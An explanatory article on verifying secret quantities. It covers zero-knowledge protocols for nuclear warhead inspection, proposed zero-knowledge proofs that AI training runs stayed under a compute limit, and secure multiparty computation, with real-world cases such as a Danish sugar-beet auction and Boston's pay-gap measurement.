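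Alexander Glaser, who studies nuclear arms control at Princeton, learned about zero-knowledge proofs from a computer scientist. With the cryptographer Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston, he looked for a measurement that would never record anything secret. Their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. He can't work out how many marbles came from the bags, and if Alice had rigged one pair, he would have had only a one-in-ten chance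 of missing it.

The version they published in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), replaces the marbles with bubbles. Its detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, and a fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. They contain no electronics for either side to tamper with. In its simplest form, the test compares one item with a *reference item* that both sides accept as a real warhead:

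1. The two sides agree on a number N, the bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source. Say N is 1,200.
2. In private, the host preloads two arrays of detectors with the complement of the warhead's neutron image. At a spot where the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, the host puts in 700.
3. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind the reference item and which behind the item under test.
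4. The host exposes both items to the neutrons, while each side checks the strength of the source with its own instrument.
5. They count the bubbles. If the item is genuine, every detector shows about 1,200.

The inspector learns nothing about the warhead from a flat reading of 1,200, because she could have predicted it before the test. She also learns nothing from the random scatter, because bubble counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, here about 35, whether the total is 700 plus 500 or 1,000 plus 200.

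Now suppose the item under test is a fake. If the host loads both arrays for a real warhead, the fake will leave a visible image. So the host loads one array for the real warhead and one for the fake, and hopes that the inspector pairs them correctly. She does so with probability 1/2. If the two sides repeat the test with fresh arrays, the fake survives five rounds with probability (1/2)^5, or 1/32, which is about 3 per cent. (Glaser and Goldston (2015), in the slides of *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 per cent, which is slightly too low.)

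Testing many items together requires less repetition. Philippe, Barak and Glaser give an example with 25 items, a reference and 26 preloaded arrays. If one item is fake, the host escapes detection only if the one matching array ends up behind it. The chance of that is 1 in 26, so the inspector catches the host 96 per cent of the time. The odds are the same if all 25 items are fake, because the host then needs the one honest array to end up behind the reference.

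### Laboratory tests

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version with seven bubble detectors. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. When the test pattern matched the reference, the readings were flat to within the expected scatter. They then tried four fakes. Three were clear from the readings: a mirror image of the pattern, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 per cent of the time, and the team suggests a stricter test or more repetitions for such cases.

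Measurement errors like this make a cheating host more likely to escape detection. In the same paper, Philippe and colleagues consider a group of ten items and a detector system that misses one mismatch in ten. A cheating host escapes if the arrays happen to match, with probability 1/10, or if they don't match and the system misses it, with probability 9/10 × 1/10, for a total of 19 per cent. Philippe and colleagues think the remaining 81 per cent chance of being caught may be enough to deter a host, especially as a failed test could reveal part of the design.

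Fast neutrons also distinguish poorly between isotopes, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a cheaper kind. A group at MIT proposed a different method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016). The host puts a foil containing secret amounts of the warhead's materials behind the warhead. A beam of high-energy light passes through both, and each isotope absorbs it at characteristic energies. The inspector sees only the combined effect of warhead and foil, but two identical warheads measured with the same foil should give the same result.

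*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reports a test of this method on plates of depleted uranium in plastic. Fakes made with lead differed from the genuine object by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one with only half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A second measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7. An alarm threshold of 3 would have classified every object correctly, but a threshold of 5, suggested in the paper to avoid false accusations, would have missed the fake with half its uranium replaced. Measuring each object took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker, and the team estimates that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 minutes to five hours for each view. The method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, since the inspector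 gets a full spectrum and might be able to infer something about the warhead from it.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes an experiment that used slow neutrons to test a cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten. Cylinders with the wrong mixture failed the test after about five minutes of measurement. A box of the same thickness as the cylinder looked identical from the front, but turning both objects by 45 and 90 degrees revealed the difference. Explosives block slow neutrons, so the host would first have to take the warhead apart and remove its plutonium core.

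These experiments show that the physics works on simple objects. None of them used a weapon or plutonium, and only the weapons laboratories could run a test that did.

### How to know that the reference is genuine

Sandia held a one-day exercise in September 2014 in which specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control looked for problems in the *Nature* protocol. Their main objection, which concerns the reference item, is that the protocol can show that objects are alike but not that any of them is a warhead. The panel saw no way round this. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues) notes that even if every item the host had declared matched every other, they could all be equivalent to "an empty container". The panel's full account, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), says that the protocol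 "essentially pushes the problem of warhead authentication elsewhere".

The usual reply is to take the reference warhead from a place where a fake would be unlikely. In Engel and Danagoulian's version, inspectors make an unannounced visit to a missile base, pick a weapon at random from those on duty, and accompany it under seal to the test site. This is reasonable because a country that put dummies on its active missiles would weaken its own deterrent. But it relies on guards, seals and surprise rather than mathematics. Someone must also watch the reference warhead for as long as inspections continue. Vavrek and colleagues call the matter an open question whose answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

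The Sandia panel also worried about honest mistakes. If an item is slightly misaligned, its edges will show up in the reading. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors will contain only the preload, and the inspector will see a negative image of the weapon. Small errors repeated over many inspections could gradually leak the design. The inspector would presumably also want to see the equipment reject a fake, to confirm that it works, but any rejection exposes some of the preload.

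The panel suggested pooling the bubbles so that nobody could tell which detector they came from. Glaser and Goldston instead proposed a physical commitment. The two sides photograph the detectors but don't develop the film. The host inspects the detectors in private and, if they show nothing secret, releases them to the inspector, who can later compare them with the film. The remedy is plausible, but the host could call off a test that is about to expose a fake.

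Verification also faces political difficulties. Marleau and colleagues note that a host might fail a test on purpose to keep its rivals guessing, citing Saddam Hussein, who wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. Another difficulty is that an interactive zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person asking the questions, because that person could have invented the transcript. Two states that complete an inspection would probably want to convince other countries too.

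No treaty has adopted a zero-knowledge protocol for warheads. New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, was due to run until February 2026 and relied on checking missiles and bombers. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) says that, after decades of research, nobody has fully developed an optimal protocol. Some current research draws on tools also used in cryptocurrency. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), for example, cites Jens Groth's 2016 paper on very short proofs, whose method Zcash adopted. Cryptography is already in use for Simmons's original problem. The seismic stations that monitor for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sign their data digitally, although the treaty has never entered into force.

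### What carries over to computing

The inspector's last-minute choice is the part of the protocol that applies best to AI training. The Sandia panel considered it one of the most valuable parts because it gives the inspector some confidence even when the host owns the equipment and guards the data. Shavit's plan for AI training also relies on random choices by inspectors. The Sandia panel thought that more than a few tens of measurements per warhead would be impractical, but a computer can answer thousands of random challenges about a committed file.

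Any device that an auditor installs in a data centre to send signed reports outside could leak secrets through a subliminal channel. The risk depends on the size of the secret. Simmons estimated that popular signature methods could hide a couple of hundred bits per signature. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 trillion bits, so leaking them at 200 bits per signature would take more than 30 billion signatures. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only two, so the key that protects the weights is at greater risk than the weights themselves. A lab can close this channel by insisting on a signature method with no random choices. The lab and the auditor would still have to agree on who builds the device. Arms-control researchers have tackled this problem by letting the host destroy a random sample of the inspector's detectors.

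Verifying training compute avoids part of the reference problem. A public definition of a warhead would reveal secrets, so inspectors need a real warhead for comparison. Training compute has a public definition, and a verifier can write a program that counts the operations in a training record. But a valid proof about an invented record would not verify any real training, just as a match between two empty containers would not verify a warhead. Borrowing from the missile-base method, a verifier could partly address this by checking that the model a company is serving to customers matches the final weights in the committed record. That would tie the proof to a real model, but it would miss a model that the company kept for its own use.

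The prover also has a different motive. A state dismantling warheads gains by presenting fakes, so inspectors examine the items it presents, whereas a lab under a compute limit gains by leaving something out of its declaration. Glaser and Goldston list covert warheads outside the inspection system as a very important problem, but set it aside. The missile plan of 1978 came closer to what a compute limit needs, because the Soviets could count the silos from space and would have received a signal from each one. Data centres are much harder to recognise from above than missile fields, and chips can run in any building with enough power and cooling.

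## Proving the size of a training run in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof of a compute limit must establish that a committed training procedure, run on committed data from committed initial weights, produced a committed final model and took no more than X FLOP. Only the commitments and X are public.

A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of data, work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change (*backpropagation*), and update the weights. If W₀ is the initial weights and W_t is the weights after step t, the prover has to show that every W_t follows from W_{t−1} and that all the steps together use no more than X operations.

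Cryptographers already call most of this a proof of training, which *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines as a proof that someone correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. The definition doesn't include a count of operations. The verifier can also usually see the training procedure, because the checking program contains it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the procedure is often a trade secret, so a frontier lab would need a proof that hides it too.

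### Why a complete proof costs so much

AI chips and proof systems do different arithmetic. A proof system works in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime, where every sum is exact. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to it twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the result gives 16,777,218.

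Earlier systems avoided this problem by converting the model to whole numbers and proving the converted calculation. Peigné and colleagues accept this for *inference*, the use of a finished model, where small rounding differences do little harm. They object to it for training because the verifier wants to know what calculation the chips actually performed.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. According to Peigné and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of proving a training run at a factor of about 5×10^5. If cost rose in proportion, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

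Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving takes so much work partly because field arithmetic can't easily use the parts of a chip that make AI fast. The prover must also commit to every intermediate value in the calculation and keep moving these values in and out of memory. Proving one small fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total and fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

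*zkDL* (2023) claims the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for image-recognition networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights. zkLLM, also from 2024, could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, but only for inference. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the weight updates, the optimizer's stored state and the random selection of data.

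VeriLoRA, published in 2026, extended proofs of training to models with 13 billion weights, with each step taking about four minutes to prove. It covers LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues, one of whom helped to develop VeriLoRA, tested it on a model with 7 billion weights. Proving a step took 5,000 times as long as the step itself for a 64-token input and 11,100 times as long for 2,048 tokens. VeriLoRA's developers had reported that proving took about 1,000 times as long.

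The same measurements show why full training would be harder to prove. VeriLoRA's checks on the frozen weights, whose commitment it can compute once and reuse, took about 11.5 seconds regardless of input length. Similar checks on intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds with longer inputs. Full training changes every weight at every step, so the prover would have to keep making new commitments to the whole model.

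Xia and colleagues found that the main bottleneck changed with the proof system and the length of the input, so there was no single bottleneck that a faster chip could remove. They tried four software improvements on zkLLM, which together reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Only three of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed for speeding up proofs had been tried on neural networks.

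Proofs of inference are improving faster than proofs of training. The company Attestable reports proving the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens a second on one chip, a result listed by Xia and colleagues. Its method works directly on 8-bit whole numbers, which suit a proof system far better than floating-point ones. Training in 8-bit whole numbers would also remove the rounding problem, but Peigné and colleagues know of no frontier model whose pre-training (the long first phase on general data) was done entirely that way. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, the more than 100 researchers at a May 2026 workshop heard that real-time proofs of inference for frontier models were increasingly plausible, while evidence about training compute was still a direction for future research.

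### Proofs about the finished model

A lab can avoid the computation needed to prove its training run by proving something about the finished model instead. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. The lab commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts. Because the lab fixes the weights first, it can't tune them to the test.

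Liang and colleagues estimated proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added the results, rather than timing complete proofs for real models. Even so, these estimates are far shorter than the time needed to prove that a lab trained such a model as it claimed.

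The name "proof of training" is misleading here, at least for anyone enforcing a compute limit. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, because the proof contains nothing about them. Two labs could reach the same score with very different amounts of compute, for instance because one had better data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving the entire training process, and bases its proof on how close the model is to an optimum. This doesn't show how many FLOP the training used either.

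Such proofs would suit rules about a finished model's scores on agreed tests, which Shavit lists among the properties a verifier might check. A lab could prove those scores without showing the model's weights. To check a limit on training compute, however, the verifier needs evidence about the run itself.

### A design based on spot checks

Peigné and colleagues start from the assumption that nobody can afford to prove every operation in a frontier run. In their design the lab commits to a record of the whole run, and proves only the parts that the verifier picks at random. Others had sampled training steps before, including the developers of two systems called zkMLaaS and VeriML. The new design keeps the training procedure secret and checks the floating-point arithmetic that the chips really performed. It works as follows:

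1. Before training, the lab publishes a hash that combines the hash of its training specification with the Merkle roots of its dataset and initial weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including its dimensions and the order of its additions. The lab also commits to a maximum number of FLOP.
2. The verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The lab runs one full training step on them and proves in zero knowledge that it followed the specification. Without this opening test, the specification would be only a statement of intent.
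3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each of the model's layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and for a batch of 2,048 tokens these values come to about 35 gigabytes. The lab publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, with each link depending on the one before, so that it can't insert or remove a step later.
4. Meanwhile, a device that belongs to the verifier hashes the traffic between the lab's machines. Otherwise the lab could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
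5. When the run ends, the verifier signs the last link of the chain, and the record is final. Only then does it reveal the random number that decides which steps and values to check. It committed to that number before training, so neither side can steer the selection.
6. For each selected step, the lab loads the stored weights, reruns the step and feeds the results to a zkVM, the kind of system that blockchains use to prove that a program ran correctly. The zkVM proves that the values match the published roots and the network record, and that the selected calculations are right. The verifier sees the proof but none of the values.

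The compute limit enters through a running counter that each of these proofs carries:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step ≤ limit

Here F(t) is the total FLOP after step t, and F_step is the FLOP in one step, which the zkVM computes from the secret specification. If Llama 3.1 405B took 100,000 equal steps, each used about 3.8×10^20 FLOP. The counter would have passed the EU's 10^25 threshold after roughly 26,000 steps and ended at 3.8×10^25, well below 10^26. The counter is public in this design, so the verifier learns the running total as well as whether the lab has stayed within the limit.

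Counting the operations adds only one addition and one comparison to each proof. Nearly all the computation goes into proving that the chips performed the operations in the specification, and over 99 per cent of that is spent on multiplying matrices, the large grids of numbers used in a model's calculations.

The zkVM represents each floating-point number as three whole numbers (its sign, exponent and digits) and checks that they obey the chip's rounding rules. Each multiply-and-add step takes about 90 *constraints*, the small equations that a proof system checks. A typical matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, with 2,048 tokens, produces about 34 million entries, each the sum of 16,384 products. Checking them all would take about 5×10^13 constraints, more than current proof systems can handle.

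Freivalds' algorithm is a well-known shortcut for checking that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less work than repeating the full multiplication. With exact arithmetic, a wrong C almost never passes. But floating-point rounding depends on the order of addition, which differs between the two sides, so the test would reject correct results. Peigné and colleagues therefore have the zkVM recompute a random sample of 4,605 of the 34 million entries.

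If a lab uses more compute than it declares by training a larger model than specified, the model's weights won't fit the declared shape or the corrections to them won't match. If the lab runs extra training steps, the network device will count more rounds of traffic than the lab declared, assuming the extra work happens on machines the device monitors.

A lab might also train on more data than it committed to. If it used twice the declared data, half the steps would use batches from outside the committed dataset, and a random challenge would miss the fraud with probability 1/2. Seven challenges would all miss it with probability (1/2)^7, which is under 1 per cent. In general, if the lab uses α times the declared data, Q challenges catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A 99 per cent chance of catching a lab that used 10 per cent more data than it declared therefore requires 49 challenges.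 Peigné and colleagues estimate that checks aimed only at compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a Llama-sized run.

### The arithmetic of random audits

All random checks of this kind follow one formula. Suppose a share p of the entries is wrong, and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so they all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, and the verifier finds at least one error with probability

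1 − (1 − p)^k

Peigné and colleagues chose k = 4,605 because it makes the chance of missing an error in 1 per cent of the entries about 10^-20. The protection weakens quickly for rarer errors:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 checks find none |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10^-20 |
| 0.1% | about 1% |
| 0.01% | about 63% |

To bring the last figure down to 10^-20, the verifier would need about 460,000 checks, a hundred times as many.

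Missing a few wrong entries may not matter much for a compute limit, because nobody can hide a large amount of extra training by altering one number in ten thousand. It would matter more for a rule about the contents of the training data, since a lab might break such a rule with a small amount of data.

The same formula applies when the verifier samples training steps. If 1 per cent of the steps are false and the verifier checks 1,000, the chance of missing every false step is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, the same number of checks has a 1 per cent chance of catching one.

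A single false step could defeat a compute limit. A lab might train a model of the declared shape for much longer on chips outside the proof, then swap those weights into the declared run at step 60,000. If it ran every other step honestly, those steps would all pass inspection. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would probably miss a single, carefully placed false step. They mention a possible upgrade that would prove every step, but don't present it as ready to use.

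A verifier who has found nothing wrong will want to know how much could still be wrong. Suppose n random audits all come back clean. If the true share of bad steps is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest p that the audits haven't made implausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean audits, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.3 per cent of the steps are bad. A run of 100,000 steps could therefore still contain about 300 bad ones.

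The rule assumes that the verifier chooses steps at random and recognises every bad step it checks. It covers only the steps in the record, and it limits the number of bad steps but not the FLOP in them. To turn 0.3 per cent of steps into a maximum amount of hidden compute, a verifier would need other evidence, such as the number of chips and the length of the run.

### Estimated costs

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B:

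| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the run exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights, using eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Target for optimised code; a trial version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | Calculated |
| Answering the verifier's challenges | about 0.33% | Calculated |

The largest item comes from fixing the order in which chips add numbers. They normally add them in whatever order they become ready, so two runs of the same step can round differently. Unless the lab fixes the order, an honest rerun won't match its record. The eight-chip test divided the work in a fairly simple way. Large runs usually also split individual matrix multiplications across chips, and fixing the order there could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time per step with existing software. Peigné and colleagues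 expect the real effect to be smaller and think custom code could remove most of it.

The final proof would be about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop could check it in milliseconds. The estimated time to develop a proof of concept fit for deployment is about 36 months from June 2026, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips.

Peigné and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate of 5×10^5. Most of the saving comes from checking less. By their figures, a proof of one full step takes about seven hours on 1,024 chips and costs $14,000. Proving all of a run's 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times as much as the training, even if only a sample of the entries in each step were checked. Checking every entry would multiply that by roughly 100,000, making the overhead as high as the earlier estimate.

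Proving a real training step may cost even more than $14,000. The estimate assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, but a run that trains on 15.6 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps must process 156 million per step. The assumed proving speed may also be optimistic, according to the same paper. These doubts matter more to a verifier who wants proofs of many full steps than to one who needs only a few cheap checks on compute.

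The scheme by Peigné and colleagues needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee than standard soundness, which lets a false statement pass with only negligible probability. They call it "detection-grade". That may be good enough against Shavit's covert adversary, who cheats only when discovery is unlikely, as long as the lab can't get what it wants by falsifying a single step.

### What nobody has demonstrated

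Their paper lists 13 open problems and ranks a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation as the riskiest. It says nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million or more weights, but this seems to contradict its own description of zkDL, which covered training for networks with tens of millions. Kaizen also handled 10 million.

The fuller version of the problem resolves the contradiction because it requires a proof that covers a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, and matches the chip's floating-point results bit for bit. zkDL proved a converted calculation for image-recognition networks, and Kaizen's network was also built for images. VeriLoRA works on large transformers, but it also converts the numbers and trains only the small add-on. Researchers have therefore proved backpropagation for networks with well over a million weights, but not in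 the form this design needs. Peigné and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof turns out to be impossible.

The design is also limited to the pre-training of *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The network computes where to send each token as it runs, so the lab can't list every operation in advance and would have to commit to these routing choices as well.

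Reinforcement learning causes a similar difficulty, because the model trains on its own answers. The proof would have to show that the model produced those answers and that the lab scored them as it claimed. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, which a fixed rule can score. In both cases they expect to extend the design without replacing it, but they also say frontier capability increasingly depends on these methods. The EU counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so a proof about pre-training alone wouldn't settle whether a lab had crossed the legal threshold.

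Training runs spread over several data centres would need a trusted device on every link, including links that different companies control. Even in a single data centre, the device monitors only traffic between machines, not traffic between chips in the same machine. Nobody has yet built an open, formally verified version that can hash traffic at the required 400 gigabits a second.

A lab could also start with a model it had already trained, and the count would omit the earlier FLOP because it starts at zero. Peigné and colleagues leave proof of where the initial weights came from to a later version. A proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT* could help by showing that the starting model does no better than chance on the verifier's tests, though a lab might manage to disguise a trained model as an untrained one.

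Honest labs could also fail the checks. Chips produce a wrong result without any warning about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run like Llama's takes around 10 million chip-hours, so it would contain 100 to 1,000 of these errors. A verifier that treats every mismatch as cheating will sometimes accuse an honest lab, but if it allows a few mismatches, a dishonest lab can try to pass off its changes as hardware errors.

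The proof software may have bugs. No zkVM has been formally verified from end to end, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs. This design would also add new circuits for floating-point arithmetic. Xia and colleagues found a bug in the version of zkLLM they tested, which still accepted a proof after a change to the model's weights because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim.

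Some designers of verification systems therefore still prefer other methods to zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes these proofs its tentative plan B, behind checking the records in sealed rooms. Xia and colleagues cite the paper by Peigné and colleagues under a newer, more cautious title, which refers to "proposals and challenges" where the original said that such verification "is possible".

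Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a follow-on project by a member of the same team, whose first goal is to verify limits on pre-training FLOP. The proposal says the project is most likely to fail by finding only protocols that are either too expensive or open to attack. In that case, the team would map the trade-off between cost and security, and might be able to prove that no protocol can be both affordable and secure.

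## Secure multiparty computation across labs and states

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a claim about its own secret data, which is enough for a rule that applies to each lab separately. But three labs might share a quota, or a developer might split one run between two cloud companies that each see only half of it. No single party could then prove the total, so the parties would have to compute it together using secure multiparty computation (MPC). Each would learn only the answer and whatever it implies about the others' figures.

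### Adding three secret numbers

Suppose labs A, B and C used 3, 5 and 4 units of training compute last year, where one unit is 10^25 FLOP. They want to know the total without telling one another their figures. In *additive secret sharing*, each lab splits its figure into random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to it. The arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits, so 203 becomes 3.

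Lab A picks two numbers at random between 0 and 99, say 40 and 71. It then works out the third share, 92, which brings the sum to 203, or 3. It keeps 40, sends 71 to B and sends 92 to C. The other labs do the same with their own figures:

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 40 | 71 | 92 | 3 |
| B's figure | 18 | 60 | 27 | 5 |
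| C's figure | 77 | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| Column total | 35 | 40 | 37 | 12 |

Each lab adds up its own column and announces the total. The three totals sum to 112, which reduces to 12, so the labs used 1.2×10^26 FLOP between them.

A chose the 71 at random, so B learns nothing from it about A's figure. Even if B and C combine their shares, they know only that A's figure is 63 plus an unseen number from 0 to 99, modulo 100. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 100, three labs that had used 40 units each would get a total of 20 instead of 120. Real systems use a far larger modulus.

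If the rule is a joint cap of 15 units, the verifier needs to know only whether the total is within it. The labs would then keep their column totals to themselves, because announcing them reveals the 12. Comparing numbers is harder than adding them, since a share gives no hint of the size of the number behind it. One solution is for each lab to share its figure one binary digit at a time. The labs can then add the figures in binary, still in shares. With seven digits, standing for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the total of 12 is 0001100. A total is 15 or less exactly when the first three digits are all 0. If those digits are p, q and r, the labs need to calculate

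(1 − p) × (1 − q) × (1 − r)

which is 1 if the total is within the cap and 0 if it isn't. They reveal only this result.

To do this they have to multiply shared numbers, which no lab can do by working on its own column. A standard method uses two random numbers, a and b, that nobody knows. The labs prepare shares of a, b and the product ab in advance. To multiply x by y, they reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are random. Then

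xy = de + db + ea + ab

Each term on the right is a public number, a shared number, or a public number times a shared one, so every lab can calculate its own share of xy.

Multiplication in secure multiparty computation (MPC) requires the labs to exchange messages. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, notes that MPC needs more communication but less computation than homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted data. The messages hardly matter for a few sums and comparisons. But training Llama 3.1 405B this way would require exchanges for roughly 10^25 multiplications, so MPC is much better suited to adding up figures about training runs than to carrying out the training.

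### Colluding labs and false figures

If A and B collude, they can subtract their own figures from the published total, 12 − 3 − 5, and learn that C used 4 units. No protocol can prevent this, because C's figure follows from the total and the other two figures. If the protocol reveals only whether the total is within the cap of 15, A and B learn only that C used at most 7 units. But several such answers can together reveal the total. If the labs also test caps of 11, 13 and 12, the answers "no", "yes" and "yes" show that the total is exactly 12. The labs would have to agree in advance which questions the protocol may answer.

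Many efficient protocols are also weaker than additive sharing against collusion, because they assume an *honest majority*, meaning that more than half of the parties don't collude. They often use Shamir secret sharing. With three parties, the owner of a secret draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each party one other point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Any two points determine the line, so two colluding parties can work out the secret even if the protocol is meant to output only "yes" or "no".

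Two rival states can't rely on an honest majority, because one cheating state is half of the parties. They could bring in a third party that both trust not to collude, or use a protocol that needs more computing resources but keeps each side's data private even if the other side cheats. In such protocols, a state that sees the answer first can usually quit before its rival gets it.

A party may also break the rules of the protocol. In the example, C could wait until A and B have announced 35 and 40, then announce 27 instead of 37, which would change the total to 2. A protocol with only *semi-honest* security doesn't prevent this. It protects only against parties that follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. *Malicious* security also protects against parties that depart from the instructions. One way to provide it is to attach a secret check value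 to each share, so that an altered share fails the check.

Neither kind of security stops a lab from lying about its own figure. Suppose C used 40 units but enters 4. The labs will calculate a total of 12 when the true one is 48, even though every later step will be correct. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the aim of MPC in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* as matching what would happen if everyone privately gave their inputs to a trusted party, who did the calculation and announced the answer, but a lab could lie to the trusted party too. C even gains an advantage, because it can add back the missing 36 and learn the true total while A and B believe the false one.

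Bluemke and colleagues therefore treat "input privacy" and "input verification" as separate problems. A partial remedy would be to make each lab prove in zero knowledge that the figure it enters matches the running FLOP count in its committed training record. A lab could still leave a run out of the record, so the verifier would also need some measurement taken at the machines.

### MPC in use

The earliest large-scale use of MPC was an auction for Danish sugar-beet farmers in January 2008. The EU had cut its support for the crop, and farmers needed to trade their production contracts so that the beets would be grown where they were most profitable. A farmer's bids would have shown Danisco, the only buyer of the beets, how productive the farm was, and Danisco could have used this in later contract negotiations. But Danisco also administered the contracts and accepted some of them as security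 for debts, so it wouldn't let the farmers run the auction without Danisco's involvement.

The two sides shared the auctioneer's job among three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that built the system. Each farmer's software encrypted the bids so that each server could work out only its own Shamir shares of them. Using these shares, the servers added up supply and demand at each price. To find the price at which supply and demand were closest, they compared the two at the middle of the price range, discarded half of the range and repeated the process. They could safely reveal the result of each comparison, because anyone who knew the final price could have worked it out. *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, in ERCIM News, reports that about 1,200 farmers took part and that the calculation covered around 25,000 tons in about thirty minutes.

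The system had only semi-honest security, and two of the three servers could have colluded to read every bid. Bogetoft and colleagues report that none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of an active attack. They wanted to avoid holding the data or being responsible for any leak. The team also decided not to add protection against malicious bidders, since farmers had a clear interest in a working auction. In a survey of the bidders, 78 per cent agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important.

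Boston has used MPC since 2015 to measure gender and racial pay gaps. Employers add huge random numbers to their pay totals, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*. They send the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party, which passes on only their sum. The university subtracts this from the sum of the masked totals to get the true total for all employers. This is additive secret sharing with two shares, so it protects each employer as long as the university and the third party don't collude.

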